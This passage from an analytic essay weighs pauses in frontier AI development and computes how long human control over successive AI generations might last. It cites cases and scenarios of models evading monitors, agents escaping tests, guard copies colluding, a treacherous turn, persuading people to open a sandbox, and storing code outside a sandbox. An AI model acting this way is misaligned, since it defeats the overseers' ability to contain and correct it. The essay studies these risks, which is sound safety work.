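| It rushes | 50 | 33 |

Each side does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If both sides trust each other to wait, neither gains by breaking an agreement to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would gain by rushing whatever the other did.

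The hopeful result depends on the numbers chosen. If the country valued the shared future at 50 instead of 70, waiting would be worth only 45 and it would rush. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government may rush anyway if it doesn't believe in the danger, and that is probably the greater obstacle.

Delay can also do harm, even if everyone waits, because a safe superintelligence might save people who would otherwise die in the meantime and might protect humanity from other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts an individual's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe without AI at about 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects this to be easy for at least the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore disagrees with people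 who would require something close to proof of safety before development resumes.

He would rather have a series of checkpoints than one long pause, with safety research continuing throughout. Amodei's proposals, published on 30 November, have that form. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. The article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, says safety work would get limited exceptions. It also describes a 14-day period after each model finishes training, in which a company could use the model for safety and security but not to advance capabilities. Under such a rule, B would have to spend its first weeks hardening the sandbox before it could help build C.

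OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may be, and raising the limit as companies prove that their safeguards work. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. GPT-6 Astra might already have trouble passing, because its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### The case against, and the replies

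A company that slows down alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between a fifth and two fifths of a lead of four to seven months, and a delay of a year or two would exceed it. Leads over other American companies may be shorter still. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that as some US companies slowed their releases, Chinese companies kept advancing and were tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks. If the developer holds B back for longer than its lead, the attack level it faces from outside keeps rising.

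This is a strong objection to slowing down unilaterally, but Amodei is asking for a law that binds every company, and many of the employees calling for a slower pace want an international effort. Carlsmith thinks governments would have some leverage over other countries, because the most capable AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. He is less confident that they could detect secret violations or verify limits on research into better algorithms. He also worries that international control could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

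Slowing down can also deprive defenders of better tools. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM 5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke in in July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to Ya Libnan, but without those models, cryptographers might have learned of the weakness only after someone had made the attack practical.

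How much defenders lose from a delay depends on who else slows down. If nobody has the stronger model, the flaws that only it can find stay hidden from attackers too. If a rival builds such a model anyway, defenders are worse off than they would have been without the delay. A company can reduce this loss by giving defenders access before the public, as OpenAI did with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government and companies in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme were among the first to get access. Early access protects the chosen organisations much better than everyone else, and it doesn't contain a model that misbehaves inside the company.

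The US government has shown little interest in slowing AI. In September, President Trump was sceptical of calls to do so. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules written by established companies to keep out competitors. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments but makers of small, specialised models cannot. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but leaves regulators to decide where to draw that line. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry.

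Both sides of the debate over slowing AI development have money at stake. UA.News cites Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would suit the leading companies because each new model costs them far more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, and his company sells the chips that new models need. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right about the danger.

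A slowdown could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies keep buying chips while holding back training, they may have enough computing power for a much larger jump when they resume. Carlsmith lists this "overhang" among the ways restraint could backfire. In the sandbox example, the developer would gain time before B but might lose some of it before C. Checkpoints that limit the size of each step would reduce this risk, but a company that is the only one observing them still has to worry about its rivals.

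The companies may not be free to agree on a joint slowdown, because competition law could treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law.

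## Whether control can last through many generations of systems

A delay gives the developer more time to prepare for the next model, but more models will follow. A very good sandbox might fail only once in a hundred generations, but a single failure could be enough to lose control. A developer that wants lasting control therefore has to consider how the risk adds up across generations.

### The control half-life

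Engels and colleagues suggest a simple formula. Suppose a new generation arrives at regular intervals of $\tau$, and each one brings the same probability $p$ of losing control permanently. The chance of still having control after time $t$ is

$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}.$$

Setting this chance to one half gives the control half-life:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

If a new generation of systems arrives every 4 months and each carries a 1% risk of losing control, the chance of still having control falls to 50% after 69 generations, or about 23 years. With a 10% risk per generation, it falls to 50% after about 26 months.

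| Risk per generation | Half-life, new generation every 4 months | Half-life, new generation every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 231 years | 693 years |
| 1% | 23 years | 69 years |
| 10% | 26 months | 6.6 years |

Engels and colleagues point out that good policy might make the risk arise less often. The last column shows how much that could help, although a model released after a year may be a bigger step up than one released after four months, and so carry a higher risk. The half-life also depends on the number of developers. If five companies each take a 1% risk every 4 months, and a failure at any of them is permanent for everyone, the half-life drops from 23 years to less than 5.

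Engels and colleagues call $p$ the "Compton constant". The name comes from a story, which they call apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues put the chance of the first nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. At that risk per generation, the half-life would be about 7,700 years. Experts have no agreed figure for superintelligence. The estimates that Engels and colleagues cite range from negligible (Yann LeCun) to 10–20% (Dario Amodei) to high enough that losing control is the default (Geoffrey Hinton). These estimates usually cover the whole arrival of superintelligence, so using them as the risk per generation would count the same danger many times.

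### What is known about the risk

Nobody has a reliable value for $p$. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and says current systems aren't capable enough for that. The escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 don't meet this definition, because people could still stop the agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of such a scenario only weakly plausible.

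*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on several kinds of behaviour and multiplies the results into one number. The scores correlated with how often models failed in test scenarios (a coefficient of 0.57). GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely. Gemini 3 Pro has similar capabilities but failed more often, which the paper links to a difference in how readily the two models evade monitors. This means the risk doesn't depend on capability alone and could fall as models improve. But the score measures how close a model is to dangerous conditions, so it can't be used as a probability in the half-life formula.

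There are also reasons to expect the risk to rise. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes companies passing their research to AI agents. People look at only a small part of the agents' work, usually after other agents have reviewed it, and will find oversight harder as the tasks become more abstract. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that capability may compound faster than people can supervise it. If the risk starts at 1% and doubles with each generation, the chance of still having control falls below one half after six generations, which takes two years instead of 23.

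A record of success should make a developer more confident, within limits. Suppose its methods are initially equally likely to be good, with a 0.1% risk of losing control per generation, or poor, with a 10% risk. After ten generations without a loss of control, the chance that they are good rises to 74%. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every generation. If the systems were only waiting until they were strong enough, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the first ten generations would have passed without a loss of control even if the methods were poor.

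### How fast the risk has to fall

If the risk of losing control is the same in every generation, however small, the chance of keeping control eventually falls toward zero. Control can last indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough from one generation to the next. The arithmetic below is an illustration and doesn't come from Engels and colleagues.

If generation $n$ carries a risk $p_n$, the chance of never losing control is

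$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

If the risk starts at 10%, it might halve with each generation, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. It might instead be 10% divided by the generation number, which gives 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on.

| Risk per generation | Still in control after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 10% divided by generation number | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0 |
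| Halves each generation | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The risk falls with each generation in both of the last two rows, but only halving gives control a chance of lasting forever, because that requires the risks of all generations to add up to a finite total. When the risk halves each time, the total never exceeds 20 percentage points, since all later risks together add up to no more than the current one. When the risk is 10% divided by the generation number, the total grows without limit. Generations 11 to 100 add about 23 points, as do generations 101 to 1,000 and generations 1,001 to 10,000. Each of these stretches removes about a fifth of the remaining chance that control lasts, so that chance keeps shrinking toward zero.

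Halving a guard's failure rate each generation is demanding when measured in Elo ratings. A guard that fails 10% of the time is rated about 380 points above the system it watches, and each halving requires it to extend that lead by another 120 to 130 points. In the slower case the lead also keeps growing, but by the hundredth generation it grows by less than 2 points per generation.

The basin described in the Redwood Research essay might produce the faster kind of fall in risk, since each generation of AI would make the next more trustworthy. The essay predicts that methods of staying in the basin will eventually scale, with little extra effort needed. It estimates a better than 90% chance of success, given a good start. If AI systems needed 20 generations to reach a stable situation, that estimate would require an average risk of no more than about 0.5% per generation. Without such a basin,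 the essay says, people would need some other outcome, such as a pause of several decades or handing over to emulated human minds.

Over a human lifetime, the first few generations matter more than whether the total risk is finite. In the slower case, the chance of still having control falls to one half after about 175 years. When the risk halves with each generation, about 17 of the 19 percentage points of eventual failure come from the first three generations, which at this pace all arrive within a year. Some people would reject even those odds. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* argues that having only probabilistic confidence in control is unacceptable when the stakes are this high, and that companies should have to show their products are safe.

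### Ways the race could end

The risk would also stop accumulating if the race ended in the defender's favour. This could happen if extra capability stopped helping the attacker, as it does in the counting game used by Engels and colleagues and would against a correct proof about the sandbox's kernel. A proof also makes the risks from each generation less independent, because one that holds against B still holds against C. Most of the risk is then that the proof or its assumptions were wrong from the start.

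But some games favour the attacker even when both sides play perfectly. In the counting game, the first player can always win by starting with 1, so a developer also has to choose a game that the defender wins. Even if the guard's rating levels off 800 points above the controlled system's, the guard still loses about 1% of the time. If each generation is a new game, the half-life is again 23 years. The attacker may also find a way around the game, through a timing leak like Spectre or by persuading someone to open the sandbox. Nobody knows whether persuasion has a limit low enough to help the defender.

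Defenders might instead always have AI as capable as the attacker's. They would need early access to each new model, enough computing power to use it and good reason to trust it. The leading companies have this advantage over outsiders for as long as their lead lasts, but a power company has it only if they share their models with it. Against B, the obvious equally capable guard is another copy of B, which may have the same faults or cooperate with the original. Equal ability isn't enough in any case, because a guard with a 400-point head start over an equally capable system fails about once in 11 attempts, which gives a half-life of 29 months.

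Defenders could do better if they also held most of the resources. Let $X$ be the share of the world's computing power that people and trustworthy systems control. If defenders can always act so that they don't expect $X$ to fall, the chance that they never lose all of it is at least as large as $X$ is today. This holds because $X$ can't exceed 1, so its average can't exceed the chance that it is above zero. Starting with 95% of the computing power would therefore give defenders at least a 95% chance of never losing all of it. But this is a weak kind of success, because defenders left with only 1% would not have kept control. Defenders may also have no way to keep $X$ from falling on average against an attacker that can steal their best model.

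The race would also end if capability growth stopped. The attack level would stay roughly constant while developers kept strengthening their protections. Stopping growth would require a rule that binds every developer indefinitely, unlike the pauses that companies have tried so far. Existing systems would remain, and the developer would still have to contain B, which might improve with better tools.

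Better algorithms would make the rule harder to enforce over time, because they reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous system. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If that continued for ten years, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about two. Progress would probably slow once large experiments stopped, but a lasting rule would have to cover research as well as chips. *On Controllability of AI* quotes another objection, that someone could copy an AI proven safe, remove its safety features and distribute the result with no way to recall it.

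### Keeping an institution's goals the same

An institution that enforced such a rule might have to outlast every government in history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could make this possible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want other things. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors and keep copies in many places, so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt it.

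Error correction can keep stored goals intact for a very long time. Suppose the goals take up a trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, the institution resets every bit to the value that most copies have. With five copies, an error survives the reset about once in 100,000 years. With nine, that happens about once in 8 quadrillion years. An institution that kept adding copies could make the yearly risk fall fast enough that the sum over all future years stays finite.

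The calculation assumes that errors are random and independent. It fails if an attacker can change every copy at once, and Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for this kind of intelligent action. When protections have to keep up with more capable AI systems, that exception covers most of what could go wrong.

The argument also depends on the systems already being aligned. Error correction preserves whatever goals the institution starts with, so if A's goals are slightly wrong, every copy will be wrong in the same way. A group that wanted to hold power permanently could use the same method.

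Even if A is aligned, copying it doesn't transfer its goals to a more capable system, B. The developer could copy the goals into B if they were stored in a separate file, but nobody knows how to isolate them in today's language models, whose behaviour depends on the same weights as the rest of their abilities. The developer could decide never to build B, or could keep A unchanged and have it judge B, which brings back the problem of a weaker system overseeing a stronger one.

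### Claims that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can't control superintelligence indefinitely. He claims that complete control is impossible in principle and that risk accumulates until something goes wrong. The second claim could be true even if the first is not.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them. He argues that none of these guarantees people both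 safety and control.

His argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it breaks the order whether it obeys or not. This shows that no system can follow every order that can be put into words. But it doesn't prevent B from staying in the sandbox and stopping when told, which is what the developer needs.

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its values differed from people's, and that people would then be neither safe nor in control. This confuses values with knowledge, since a doctor who wants exactly what the patient wants can still give useful advice by knowing more about medicine. His stronger argument is that people who leave every decision to such an adviser have given up control, even if they like the results.

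Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide for every program whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. As with the containment theorem, a developer can still refuse every program that it can't check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a related limit in its title, and the same reply applies.

Yampolskiy himself allows for an equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for control, and the system is still very useful and carries only limited risk. *On Controllability of AI* also quotes a stricter test from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a proof that stable goals are impossible would have to show that no AI can keep a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" through many rounds of modifying itself. This bound is close to the condition that total risk stays finite, but it also requires the total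 to be low. Neither the paradox nor Rice's theorem shows that an AI must exceed it.

### The claim that risk accumulates

Yampolskiy's other argument is stronger. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He says defenders can keep up for a while but not indefinitely, because the gap in ability eventually becomes too large and an attacker needs only one exploit. Fridman says Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 99.99% or higher.

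That figure doesn't require a very high risk from any one generation. If a new generation arrives every 4 months, a century has 300 of them, and a constant 3% risk from each would bring the chance of losing control to 99.99%. For a 90% chance of keeping control throughout the century, the average risk per generation would have to be below about 1 in 2,800. People who think each generation is fairly safe could therefore still reach a conclusion close to Yampolskiy's, unless they also expect the risk to fall.

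Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion doesn't show that the risk can't fall. Perpetual motion is impossible because a machine can't produce energy from nothing, but a developer can put new energy, chips and research into protection with every generation. Error correction uses energy in this way to keep a message intact. *Designing for perpetual control* extends the comparison to a machine that keeps learning and changing itself. It suggests that only a tiny fraction of the possible changes might be safe, and concludes that built-in corrections would eventually fail. That conclusion would follow if the corrections always missed some fixed share of the dangerous changes, but the essay doesn't show that they must. A commenter notes that humanity also keeps learning, and that greater intelligence brings both greater risks and better ways to deal with them.

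*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Yampolskiy's reasoning premise by premise. One premise is that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has managed this, but most bugs don't let a system escape, and a developer with several layers of defence can survive some that would. Another premise is that people get no second chance. This is true of a permanent loss of control, but the escapes of 2026 were warnings companies could learn from.

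Yampolskiy's reasoning is harder to answer for systems that change themselves. *Why They Disagree* includes the premise that such a system can store part of its code elsewhere in the world, so that a proof about the original no longer covers all of it. The sandbox can prevent this while B is inside, but once B is doing useful work on many other computers, the developer no longer knows where all its parts are. He is also right that the gap in ability works against people if AI keeps improving and they don't. To keep the risk falling, people would have to rely more and more on AI systems they can't check themselves.

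People could also lose control without any system escaping. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual path in which AI becomes useful at most tasks, displaces human workers and leaves people with less and less autonomy. No single generation causes the loss, so the half-life formula doesn't apply. According to the paper, this is hard to prevent at the source because people want the capabilities that cause it. Stronger sandboxes would do little to prevent this, because people would be giving up control through their own choices.
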